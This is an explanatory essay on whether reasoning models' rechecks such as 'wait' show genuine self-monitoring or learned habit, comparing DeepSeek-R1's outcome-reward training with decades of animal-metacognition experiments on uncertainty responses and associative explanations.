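# Telling self-monitoring from habitual rechecking in reasoning models

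## What would it mean for a recheck to be self-monitoring?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long solution, called a trace, before it gives its answer. Traces contain many passages in which the model questions or verifies something it has already written, and each such passage is a recheck. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one such model, notes that these passages often open with "wait" or "alternatively". A person who wrote "wait, let me recheck" would usually be in doubt about something, but it is not obvious that the same is true of a model. Some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty already count such words as doubt, as *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out.

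*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1. Its supplement contains a good example of a recheck, in a full trace on a competition problem. In the problem, n positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the one n that makes Sₙ a whole number. R1 reaches Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289) and then writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It lists five steps, changes none of them, adds "Yeah, that seems to check out" and goes on to the right answer, n = 12.

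The trace is consistent with two explanations. The model may have rechecked because something in its processing registered a raised chance of error at that point, though there turned out to be no error. Or it may have written "wait, that seems too simple" because phrases like that tend to follow in its training text when a long expression simplifies to a short one, in which case it would have written the phrase whether or not the work was wrong.

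R1's training does make habit a plausible explanation for the recheck. DeepSeek sampled several solutions per question from a partly trained version of R1, kept only the ones with correct answers, and used about 600,000 of them for further training. This trace is one of the company's examples of that data. So DeepSeek trained the next version of the model on text that included, among many other things, "Wait, that seems too simplified" after a correct derivation.

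### Training on outcome reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training on web pages and books yields a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) directly to its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

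The model received a fixed prompt with instructions to write its reasoning first and its answer second, in separately marked sections. It wrote 16 solutions for each question. On mathematics problems, a program compared each final answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with a further reward for following the format. This is called outcome reward because nobody graded the reasoning steps.

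The training algorithm, called GRPO, then scores each solution against the others for the same question:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and leave the format reward aside. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that every token in a solution carries the same score. A "wait" in a correct solution therefore gets the same credit as the algebra that solved the problem, even if the "wait" did nothing.

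This is crude, but it works very well for accuracy. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and one trace from R1-Zero's training became famous. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and some lines later wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here". It then started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues wrote that this was an aha moment for them too, letting them witness "the power and beauty of RL".

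The fourth-degree equation the model wrote before the outburst is correct, because it follows from expanding (a − x²)² = a + x. The published excerpt omits the lines between the equation and the outburst, so the model may have made an error there, or it may have been stuck with an equation that is awkward to solve. The best-known recheck in the field is therefore not a clear case of a model catching a mistake.

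DeepSeek also counted a set of "reflective" words, which became five to seven times as frequent over training, although the set includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interpreted the spike as the model learning a new form of reflection at a particular stage. But at step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum length of a solution, and the traces suddenly became longer. Longer traces have room for more of every word, so length alone may explain some of the later rise.

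DeepSeek was more cautious about the finished R1 than its readers were. Before the main training, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more the same way, because users like reasoning that sounds like a person thinking. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 writes "I". DeepSeek warns in the supplement that this style may create unwarranted trust, and that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The example with n = 12 comes from a model already trained on these rewritten traces.

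Where the word "wait" came from also matters. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and found "Aha" and "wait" already in its answers. In one answer, the model interrupts a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Kou and colleagues tracked "wait" through the training histories of many open models. The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning to a base model without it, while accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. By contrast, fine-tuning such base models on other models' traces introduced the word in 13 of 14 cases.

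This means the word alone isn't evidence that reinforcement learning created reflection from nothing. It doesn't show what triggers the word now. A word learned by imitation can still be a response to mistakes, as when children pick up "oops" from adults but say it mostly when they have dropped something.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists who study animal minds have argued over a similar puzzle since the 1990s. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, by the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming, describes Natua, a dolphin whom the psychologist David Smith trained to choose one lever after a high tone and another after a low one. A third lever let him skip to an easier trial. Natua learned to press it only when the tones were hard to tell apart, and pressed it more often the longer he had wavered. An animal that skips the hard trials looks as if it knows that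 it is unsure, as does a model that writes "wait". In both cases, the observer sees a well-timed action and wants to know what produced it.

The standard terms for self-monitoring come from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an action. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Either can occur without the other, since a system may have full information about a process but no influence on it, or may issue commands without receiving any feedback.

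Writing a recheck is an act of control, since it changes what the model does next. A recheck is habitual if whether the model writes it does not depend on how likely the current work is to be wrong. Such a recheck would be control without error monitoring. Monitoring can also occur without control, since a model might have an internal signal that its answer is probably wrong but continue without rechecking.

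Poor control also doesn't prove that monitoring is missing. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they later recalled only 49% of the items. The students were presumably keeping some track of their learning, yet they stopped studying far too early. Similarly, a recheck that fails to fix an error may still have been a response to it.

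Nelson and Narens also treat people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, much as an optician studies a telescope's distortions instead of trusting the view. A model's "Wait, that seems too simplified" deserves the same treatment. Research on language models has often been looser about what counts as metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking). In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition for these systems and noted that researchers often apply the term to any reflection on an output followed by a revision.

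### Public cues and private signals

An obvious alternative explanation for Natua's use of the third lever is that the dolphin had learned which tones tended to go unrewarded. An observer with a tone meter could have pressed the lever at the right moments without knowing anything about the dolphin's state of mind. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton (2009) concluded that associative learning and similar mechanisms could account for many of the published results without access to private mental states. Hampton's comment *Focusing the uncertainty* (2009) distinguishes metacognition based on publicly observable stimuli from metacognition based on private states.

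A public cue is information that an outside observer could also use. For an animal, public cues include the stimulus and the animal's own hesitation, which an observer can time. For a reasoning model, they include the question and all the text so far, with signs such as a problem that looks hard, a long derivation, a suspiciously neat result, or a visible arithmetic slip.

A private signal is information about the subject's own processing that is not available from outside. Suppose that in the middle of a calculation, the model gives "7" a probability of 0.41 and "9" a probability of 0.40, then writes "7". The trace shows only the 7, not how close the two probabilities were. A model that rechecked because of the near tie would be using information that readers of the trace don't have.

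"Private" here means unavailable to someone who has only the trace to read. A researcher with the model's weights can still recompute those two probabilities from the text, much as electrodes in a monkey's frontal cortex can pick up activity that tracks the monkey's confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, use this kind of privileged access to distinguish knowing one's own mind from working out somebody else's. They add that language models may not separately evaluate their own processing unless something prompts them to.

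### The claim to be tested

With these distinctions the question becomes a claim that evidence can count for or against:

> A model's rechecks are self-monitoring if the model is more likely to recheck when its current work is more likely to be wrong, and if public cues alone do not explain this pattern.

The claim is about a pattern across many traces, so no single "wait" can confirm or refute it, including the one in the n = 12 example.

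The first half requires that P(recheck | wrong) be greater than P(recheck | right). Kou and colleagues have already found some evidence for this. They took correct partial solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error, and let models continue from both. A version of the open model OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of the cases without, so its rechecks are not purely habitual. But the experimenters had put the error into the text, where any competent reader could find it, and the model may have caught it just as it would catch an error in someone else's work. That would be proofreading, which is useful but is neither habit nor self-monitoring in the sense defined here.

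The claim needs its second half because public cues can make rechecking look convincingly like self-monitoring. In an invented example, a model could recheck at 100 points in hard problems, where its work is wrong half the time, and at 100 points in easy problems, where its work is wrong 10% of the time. It rechecks at 60% of the hard points and 20% of the easy ones, regardless of whether it has made a mistake.

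| | Wrong states | Rechecks after them | Right states | Rechecks after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Easy problems | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Together | 60 | 32 (53%) | 140 | 48 (34%) |

Overall, rechecks follow wrong states much more often than right ones, but the difference disappears within each row. The model is responding to how hard the problem looks, which an outside observer can also see.

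Self-monitoring therefore requires that a recheck be more likely when the work is wrong than when it is right, even when the public cues are equal: P(recheck | wrong, c) > P(recheck | right, c), where c stands for those cues. c can't be the complete text, because the complete text already determines whether the work is right, which leaves nothing to compare. A workable choice is the judgement of an outside reader, such as a second model at least as able as the first, which sees the question and the trace and estimates how likely the work is to be wrong. If rechecks are still more common on wrong work among moments that this reader rates alike, the model's own processing supplied information that the reader missed.

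All of this concerns function and leaves open whether a model in doubt experiences anything. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a live dispute over whether metacognition requires awareness. It distinguishes declarative metacognition, which involves attributing mental states to oneself in a language-like way, from procedural metacognition, which is less demanding. Fleming gives the example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Watson computed a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer. That is monitoring and control, and calling it so doesn't require crediting Watson with feelings.

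### Clever Hans, and the opposite mistake

The standard warning against generous interpretation is the case of Clever Hans, a horse who appeared in the 1900s to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. He was responding to small movements that his questioners made without knowing it, and he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) use the case to urge anyone testing an AI system to first rule out simpler explanations for an impressive performance. For rechecks, the equivalent of the questioner's movements is any feature of the text that tends to accompany errors.

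The same paper gives equal weight to the opposite mistake, which is to deny a capacity because the test was poor. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, because they failed when an experimenter put a treat in a container and moved it behind a screen. Later work found that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs do have the ability. Arithmetic tests can underestimate language models in a similar way. The models read text as tokens, which split long numbers into uneven chunks, and their arithmetic improves greatly when experimenters reduce that problem.

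A test that only counts "wait" could go wrong in the same way. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens, while it opens sentences with "but" 98 times and with "perhaps" 28 times. A search for "wait" would miss nearly all of any checking this model does.

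## Can reward history alone explain why animals decline hard trials?

Natua's third lever is an early example of the uncertainty response, an option that lets the animal skip the current trial. The standard objection to treating a skip as evidence of doubt is the associative one, that the animal has learned from past rewards when skipping is worthwhile and needs no sense of its own uncertainty. The objection is serious because a few lines of arithmetic can reproduce the animals' behaviour. Experimenters have redesigned the test several times to get results that the arithmetic can't reproduce, and modellers have defended or adjusted it in response.

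### The dolphin and the monkeys

In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) describe the dolphin experiment that Smith's group first published in 1995. On each trial, Natua heard a repeating tone. The "high" response was right if the tone was exactly 2,100 Hz, and the "low" response was right if it was anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. Right answers earned food, wrong answers brought a timeout during which he could earn nothing, and skipping brought an easier trial.

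Natua mostly answered "low" for tones well below 2,100 Hz, and answered "high" more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. At his threshold, the pitch where he gave the two answers equally often, he was only guessing. He skipped most often near this threshold, with a peak at 14 Hz below 2,100 Hz, about an eighth of a semitone. He also wavered most there, whereas on easy trials he swam at the response paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics.

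In 1997 the group gave rhesus monkeys a visual version of the test, in which they had to judge whether a box of randomly scattered bright pixels was sparse or dense. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes a later run with a macaque called Murph. His boxes came in 60 levels of density. "Sparse" was right for the lower 30 and "dense" for the upper 30. A right answer earned food and a wrong one led to a timeout. The uncertainty response brought up the next trial with no reward or feedback.

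Over about 3,000 trials, Murph skipped most often around levels 30 and 31, where the boundary lay, and rarely at the extremes. Humans often produce the same curve in such tasks, and they explain that they skipped because they were unsure. Smith and his co-authors point out that macaques give no such explanation.

### A model with no doubt in it

Natua mostly got timeouts for tones near his threshold, so he may simply have come to dislike answering them. To see how far this idea goes, imagine an animal that stores a value for each response to each stimulus. A standard learning rule updates the value V after every trial:

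V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward the animal just received and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If "sparse" always earns a reward of 1 at some density, the value of "sparse" at that density rises towards 1.

In an invented density task with ten levels, "sparse" is right for levels 1 to 5 and "dense" for 6 to 10. Training starts with the easiest boxes, so "sparse" reaches a value of 1 at level 1 and "dense" at level 10. Each value generalises to similar boxes, falling by 30% with each step away from its end of the scale. Skipping has the same consequence at every level, so its value is fixed, say at 0.30. The animal always picks the option with the highest value.

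The animal's eyesight is also slightly noisy. It sees a box at its true level half the time, one level too low a quarter of the time, and one level too high a quarter of the time.

| True level | Value of "sparse" at this level | Value of "dense" at this level | Trials skipped | Accuracy when it cannot skip | Accuracy on trials it takes when it can skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
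| 4 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the animal sees a level 5 box as level 4, answering "sparse" is worth 0.34, more than skipping. If it sees the box as level 5 or 6, both answers are worth at most 0.24, so it skips. It therefore skips 75% of level 5 boxes, but none below level 3 or above level 8. Its skip rate peaks at the boundary, as Murph's did, although nothing in the model represents doubt.

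The last two columns matter because many researchers had relied on them. An animal that knows when it is unsure should do better on trials it chose to take than on trials it had to take, since it will have skipped the ones it would get wrong. The invented animal shows this advantage at levels 5 and 6. On trials it has to take, it misjudges every level-5 box that it sees as level 6, but when it can skip, it skips all of those boxes, along with the ones it correctly sees as level 5.

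The example also passes the previous section's test for models, which is whether the response is more common on wrong work when public cues are equal. Among boxes at level 5, the animal skips all the ones it would have got wrong and two-thirds of the ones it would have got right. An observer who measured the pixels couldn't pick out the wrong ones this way, because the observer doesn't know how the box looked to the animal on that trial. Passing therefore shows that information inside the animal guides the response, but that information may be only an impression of the box, with no judgement about how reliable the impression is.

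### Rats, risk and belief

Smith's own group published a model of this general kind in 2008, in which the strength of each trained response fades exponentially with distance from the stimulus for which it was rewarded. In 2009, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti compared it in *Metacognition in animals* with their own "behavioral economic model", which derives the values from payoffs. They applied their model to an experiment by Foote and Crystal in which rats heard sounds lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to report whether each was shorter or longer than 4 seconds. A right answer earned the full amount of food, a wrong answer earned none, and skipping always earned half.

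In the model, a sound creates a noisy impression x, and the expected payoff for answering "short" is

Q(short | x) = P(short | x) × A^c

where A is the amount of food and c describes the animal's attitude to risk. The payoff for skipping is (A/2)^c. If c is 1, a rat values food in proportion to its amount and has no reason to skip, because even a coin flip between two answers is worth half the food on average. Many animals, however, prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, which corresponds to a c below 1. The best fit to the rats was c = 0.46. Since 0.5 to the power of 0.46 is about 0.73, the modelled rat skips whenever its chance of being right falls below 73%.

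The model fitted the skipping curve reasonably well, though it predicted too little skipping at the easiest durations. It fitted accuracy less well, predicting that having the choice to skip would help at every duration, while the rats gained only at the hardest. Jozefowiez and colleagues regard these misses as irrelevant to their main point that a model without metacognition meets the field's two usual criteria for it: more skipping on harder trials, and better accuracy on trials the animal chose to take.

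That point holds, but the model computes P(short | x), the probability that "short" is the right answer, which is very close to what most people would call confidence. The modellers reply, in effect, that their animal always picks the highest payoff and that the model doesn't include uncertainty as such. The formula fits both accounts, because a rat could get the same numbers by remembering how often each answer had paid off after similar impressions, without ever assessing its own judgement.

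The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended a version of the objection that replaces associations with beliefs and desires. On his view, an animal's action depends on how strongly it believes and wants things. Suppose a monkey believes with strength 0.55 that a box is dense, values food at 1 and counts a timeout as −2. Answering "dense" is then worth 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so skipping is better even if it earns nothing. The monkey's belief is about the box and its desires are about food and waiting, so none of them is about its own mind. This version is harder to dismiss than the associative one because it allows the animal quite sophisticated reasoning and makes the same predictions in any task where the animal weighs risks sensibly.

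### Taking the rewards away

If reward history explains skipping, then interfering with the rewards should disrupt it. Many experimenters, including Foote and Crystal, gave food for skipping itself, so an animal might skip to get the food however sure it was. Smith's group removed this reward in an experiment where two monkeys judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a central number that changed between sessions. Skipping brought only the next randomly chosen trial, yet the monkeys still skipped most when the number of dots was near the central number.

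So food for skipping isn't necessary, but skipping still lets the animal avoid timeouts. Jozefowiez and his co-authors found the concern puzzling, because even an animal with perfect self-knowledge needs a reason to skip. Someone who can win 100 dollars on a test and loses nothing by failing should always take it, even if they know that they don't know the answers. Skipping must be worth something, as they argue, but giving no food for it is still the better design, since it removes one reason to skip that has nothing to do with how hard the trial is.

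Another approach was to prevent any particular stimulus from becoming unpleasant. In 1997 Shields and colleagues showed monkeys two boxes at once and trained them to report whether their densities were the same or different. They mixed several absolute densities, so no single density marked a hard trial. The monkeys still skipped most often when the two boxes were barely distinguishable, and their response curves correlated at 0.98 with those of six humans. This rules out a learned dislike of certain boxes as the explanation. The monkeys could still have learned to dislike small differences, but that explanation requires treating the difference between two boxes as a stimulus.

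Smith and colleagues warn against calling everything a stimulus to preserve the associative account. They argue that if an animal could report doubts about a proof of God's existence, nobody would attribute that to stimulus control. That is true, but a small difference in density is much more like a tone than a proof, so the example doesn't rule out stimulus control for density judgments.

The learning rule above works only if each reward can be matched to the stimulus and response that earned it. In 2006, Smith's group removed that link by making monkeys complete a whole block of density trials before they got any feedback. The monkeys then received all the food for the block's right answers, followed by all the timeouts for its errors, so they couldn't use the order to match feedback to individual trials. Outcome reward is similar because a single score covers every token in a model's trace.

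One of the two monkeys still skipped adaptively. The boxes were divided into 26 density bins, with the true boundary between bins 13 and 14, but he placed it at about bin 9. He was right on 95% of the bin-6 boxes he attempted and only 24% of the bin-13 boxes. Yet he skipped both equally often, and his skipping fell off evenly on either side of bin 9. If he had been avoiding boxes that had gone badly, he would have skipped bin 13 far more than bin 6. Smith and colleagues concluded that his skipping followed how he had organised the task, contrary to all associative interpretations.

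The result excludes the simplest associative account, in which an animal avoids each stimulus in proportion to how often it has failed on that stimulus. It doesn't exclude all associative accounts, as the invented animal shows. Suppose the animal's value for "dense" generalises more widely than its value for "sparse", falling by 20% per step instead of 30%, and skipping is worth 0.35. The animal now skips when a box looks like level 4 or 5, so its boundary has moved below the true one.

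It skips 75% of the boxes at both level 4 and level 5. At level 4, it attempts only the boxes that look like level 3, calls them sparse and is always right. At level 5, it attempts only those that look like level 6, calls them dense and is always wrong. The monkey showed a less extreme version of this pattern, skipping both levels equally often despite very different accuracy on them.

This animal needed rewards only at the two ends of the scale. The real monkey had received some there, because the experimenters gave him brief periods of immediate feedback on the easiest boxes when he moved to a new range of densities. The experiment therefore did not remove every source of value. A defender of the associative account would still have to explain why the monkey's values were lopsided, which is an extra assumption made after seeing the data.

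Couchman and colleagues went further by switching monkeys trained on density to judging whether lines were short or long, or whether ellipses were round or flat, again with feedback only at the end of a block. Any values the monkeys had learned for pixel densities would be of little use in these tasks. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials, and *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, published in 2010, proposed that they might be monitoring their own decisions, though not necessarily with full self-awareness.

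This makes it very unlikely that the monkeys carried over a stored list of bad stimuli. But they still had to learn which response went with long lines and which with short ones, presumably from the feedback at the end of each block. If delayed feedback could teach them that, it could also have given the easiest lines some value, which is all the first invented example requires.

### Le Pelley's model and the replies

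In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) argued that simple reinforcement learning could explain the result of Couchman and colleagues. His model keeps a strength for each pairing of stimulus and response, updates these strengths over trials and uses them to guide later choices. His account challenged the main conclusion Smith's group had drawn from deferring the feedback, which was that the delay ruled out an explanation based on reward.

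Smith's group did not accept this. *Animal metacognition* (2014), by Smith, Couchman and Beran, called the associative descriptions "failed". Their response to the commentaries on it, *A tale of two comparative psychologies* (2014), reported a strong consensus that researchers must look beyond associationism. Le Pelley's commentary was titled "Primate polemic", so at least one commentator probably disagreed.

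A common associative claim is that animals skip trials because skipping brings the next reward sooner. The 2009 article points out that in many experiments, an animal that skipped every trial would never earn anything. Skipping brings food sooner only if the animal can already pick out the hard trials, so the claim assumes the ability it is supposed to explain. This is a good objection to the loose claim, but it doesn't apply to a model like the one in the table, where the stored values pick out the hard trials.

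The group also cited differences between species. Six capuchin monkeys easily learned a "middle" response that earned food for boxes of intermediate density. For the same boxes, they hardly used a skip response that earned no food. The experimenters then raised the timeout to 90 seconds, long enough for about 30 correct trials, and five of the six still hardly skipped. Smith and his co-authors argue that if skipping were ordinary associative learning, animals this good at associative learning would have learned to do it.

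An associative theorist could draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The capuchins learned the response that earned food and ignored the one that didn't, as one would expect from a reward-based theory. The long timeouts weaken this reply, since avoiding them was worth a lot of food. Even so, an animal may learn slowly from losses it has avoided, and the comparison doesn't show that the capuchins specifically lacked monitoring.

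Smith and colleagues gave a more fundamental reply in a 2015 article. They fitted two models to Murph's data, each with two parameters. The associative model had one parameter for how quickly errors weaken a response and another for the fixed attractiveness of skipping. On average, its predictions missed his actual response rates by less than two percentage points. The "metacognitive" model, in which Murph skips whenever his impression of the density falls between two criteria, missed by 1.4 points.

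When they fitted the second model to the predictions of the first, the two differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Similarly, every percentage in the table stays the same if we delete all the values and give the animal a rule to skip whenever a box looks like level 5 or 6. One could call this rule a pair of confidence criteria or a summary of past rewards, and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer either name.

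So an associative model's good fit can't show that an animal is merely associative. Smith and his co-authors call that inference affirming the consequent, like concluding that it is raining because someone is carrying an umbrella. A good fit doesn't prove their own model either. But the associative models do show that the skipping curve and the accuracy advantage are not enough to establish monitoring, and the equivalence of the models strengthens that conclusion.

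### Does the simpler explanation win?

Jozefowiez and colleagues appealed to Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. They wrote that it "almost compels" the conclusion that the animals lack metacognition. They also complained that metacognition wasn't yet a proper explanation, because nobody had supplied a working model of it. In their view, a model that includes metacognition would have to account for the data better than models without it. The failure of one associative model, even their own, would prove nothing, because another might succeed.

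Comparative psychologists have a rule for such cases, Morgan's canon, which forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, argues that associative learning should always be considered as an explanation for clever behaviour but never accepted by default. She considers it very plausible because researchers have found it in every major group of vertebrates and in insects and molluscs, and because it contributes to human judgements about causes.

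But she finds no good reason to prefer it when the evidence supports both explanations equally. Morgan's justification for the canon was faulty, and he did not think that simplicity was the right way to choose between theories. Evolutionary arguments sometimes favour the lower explanation and sometimes the higher one. There are also several kinds of simplicity, such as having fewer causes, needing fewer repeated steps, placing less load on memory or treating similar behaviour alike, and these can favour different explanations.

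Smith's two models had the same number of parameters, so counting parameters doesn't help choose between them. The 2015 article argues that because monkeys and humans produce nearly identical curves and have related brains, it is simpler to explain both in the same way. Jozefowiez and his co-authors had also considered a shared explanation, suggesting that if a model without metacognition accounts for the monkeys, it may account for the humans too. Preferring one explanation for both species therefore doesn't settle whether that explanation should include metacognition.

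Heyes argues that the only way forward is to state both explanations in enough detail that they predict different results, and then test them. Her example is an experiment in which chimpanzees preferred tokens that fed a partner as well as themselves, which the experimenters suggested showed sensitivity to others' needs. Heyes points out that the food came wrapped in noisy paper. The chimpanzees may have learned to like the rustling because it came just before each treat, and feeding two animals made twice as much of it. Silent wrapping would separate the two explanations, since only the rustling explanation gives a reason for the preference to disappear.

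The uncertainty debate has at least one experiment of this sort. In 2013 Smith's group gave macaques a second task during the density test. The extra load should affect all three responses about equally if skipping is a learned reaction to a stimulus, like "sparse" and "dense", but should disrupt skipping more if it depends on working memory or deliberate attention. It disrupted skipping far more than the other two. The value model in the table can't reproduce this result, because it treats skipping as just another option with a value. A modeller could add a limited supply of attention that only skipping uses, but would then have to explain why the other responses don't use it.

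This is better evidence against simple association than any of the curves, but it doesn't show what the monkeys were attending to. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers accepts Smith's criticism of the associative explanations but separates executive control, the deliberate management of attention and action, from metarepresentation, having thoughts about one's own mental states. Researchers often use the same name for both. A monkey may need executive control to weigh a risky choice, in which case a second task would disrupt its skipping even if it had no thoughts about its own uncertainty.

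The associative account has lost support since then. The 2024 review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the behaviour, but it also finds that none of the usual tests entirely rules out other explanations. Beran (2019), one of Smith's long-standing collaborators, wrote that important challenges remain, as they had ten years earlier. Much of the difficulty in the pitch and density tasks is that the tone or box is present when the animal decides, so its impression of the stimulus can always serve as the cue, whatever the experimenters do with the rewards. Memory tests can avoid this by removing the stimulus before the animal chooses whether to skip the trial.

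## Which animal experiments rule out cues that can be seen or felt?

Removing the tone or box before the animal decides takes away one cue, but the animal can still notice that a delay was long, hear a noise in the room or feel itself hesitate over the answers. Hampton's 2009 review sorts the possible explanations for behaviour that looks metacognitive into four groups.

An environmental cue is anything outside the animal that tends to accompany hard trials, such as the pitch of a tone, the similarity of two pictures or the length of a delay. An animal that has often failed after long delays can learn to skip after long delays.

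The animal's own behaviour can also serve as a cue. A monkey that doesn't know which picture to touch tends to look back and forth and respond slowly. This wavering happens when no response is strong, so it need not mean that the monkey knows it doesn't know. But the monkey can learn that it usually fails trials on which it wavers, and skip a trial when it notices itself wavering.

Response competition requires even less learning. In most experiments the answers and the skip option are available together, and the animal can make only one response. It responds immediately if its tendency to choose one answer is strong, but if its tendencies to choose any of the answers are all weak, it skips more often by default.

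The remaining explanation is a private signal, such as a sense of how weak a memory is. Hampton calls this introspection. He compares being asked whether you remember the title of a particular book with being asked whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about your profession. You have to search your own memory to answer the first question, whereas a friend could answer the second about as well as you could.

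Since animals can't describe a private signal, Hampton infers one only by excluding the alternatives. He rated several experiments by how well they do this:

| What the animals did | Environmental cues | Own behaviour as a cue | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dolphin skipped hard tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys skipped items from the middle of a list | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
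| Rats declined to judge sounds of middling length | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Apes and monkeys looked into tubes before choosing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys bet on answers they had just given | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys declined memory tests before seeing them | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

### Declining a memory test before it appears

In 1998, Smith's group published an experiment on memory for lists. Two monkeys saw four random polygons in a row, then a single polygon, and either reported whether it had been in the list or skipped the trial. They remembered polygons from the start and end of the list best, and skipped more often when the polygon came from the middle. The experimenters assigned 101 polygons to the positions at random, so, unlike in the pitch and density tasks, nothing on the screen during the test showed which trials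 were hard.

However, the polygon and the skip option were on the screen together, so hesitation or response competition could still explain the skipping. Both monkeys also skipped most often when the test polygon had not been in the list. Abel did relatively poorly on those trials and so had reason to skip them, but Baker was usually right. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to give those answers, because Baker may have been skipping when he was slow, whether or not he was likely to be wrong.

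In Hampton's own experiment, reported in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), two rhesus monkeys had to decide whether to take a memory test before they saw it. Each monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and then waited through a delay, which Hampton had lengthened in training until they were right only some of the time. On some trials, they could then accept or decline the test. If they accepted, they had to pick out the picture from among others, and a right answer earned a favourite food. If they declined, they always got a less attractive food. On other trials, they had to take the test.

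As in the density task, declining raises accuracy on the remaining trials only if the animal declines the ones it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. If it must take every test, it is right 70% of the time: 60% from memory, and a quarter of the other 40% from luck. Declining 40% of the tests at random would leave its accuracy on the others at 70%, while declining exactly those for which it has forgotten the picture would raise it to 100%.

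Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on the tests they had to take. They decided before the answers appeared, so they could not have been hesitating over them, and accepting a test did not compete with touching its pictures. The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys could not have learned to avoid particular ones.

Hampton then added trials with no picture to remember. The delay and the choice followed as usual, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. On these trials he could be sure the monkey had no memory of a picture, whereas on an ordinary trial an experimenter can only guess whether it has forgotten. The monkeys also declined more often when he lengthened the delay.

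The no-sample result is weaker evidence on its own. Anyone watching the screen would notice the missing picture, and a monkey might decline a test because the trial was strange. But strangeness can't explain why the monkeys did better on chosen tests during ordinary trials. Hampton considers another explanation, in which a monkey has an attentive and an inattentive state, perhaps with different postures, and learns to decline when it feels inattentive. This explains the no-sample trials too only if seeing a picture triggers the attentive state.

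Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, writes that researchers came to treat this experiment as the gold standard. But he argues that its results can be explained without metacognition, because a version of the associative models from the previous section can reproduce even the no-sample result. In this version, the fixed value of declining competes with the strength of a memory, which fades over the delay. An animal that was shown no picture has no memory to compete with declining, so it declines.

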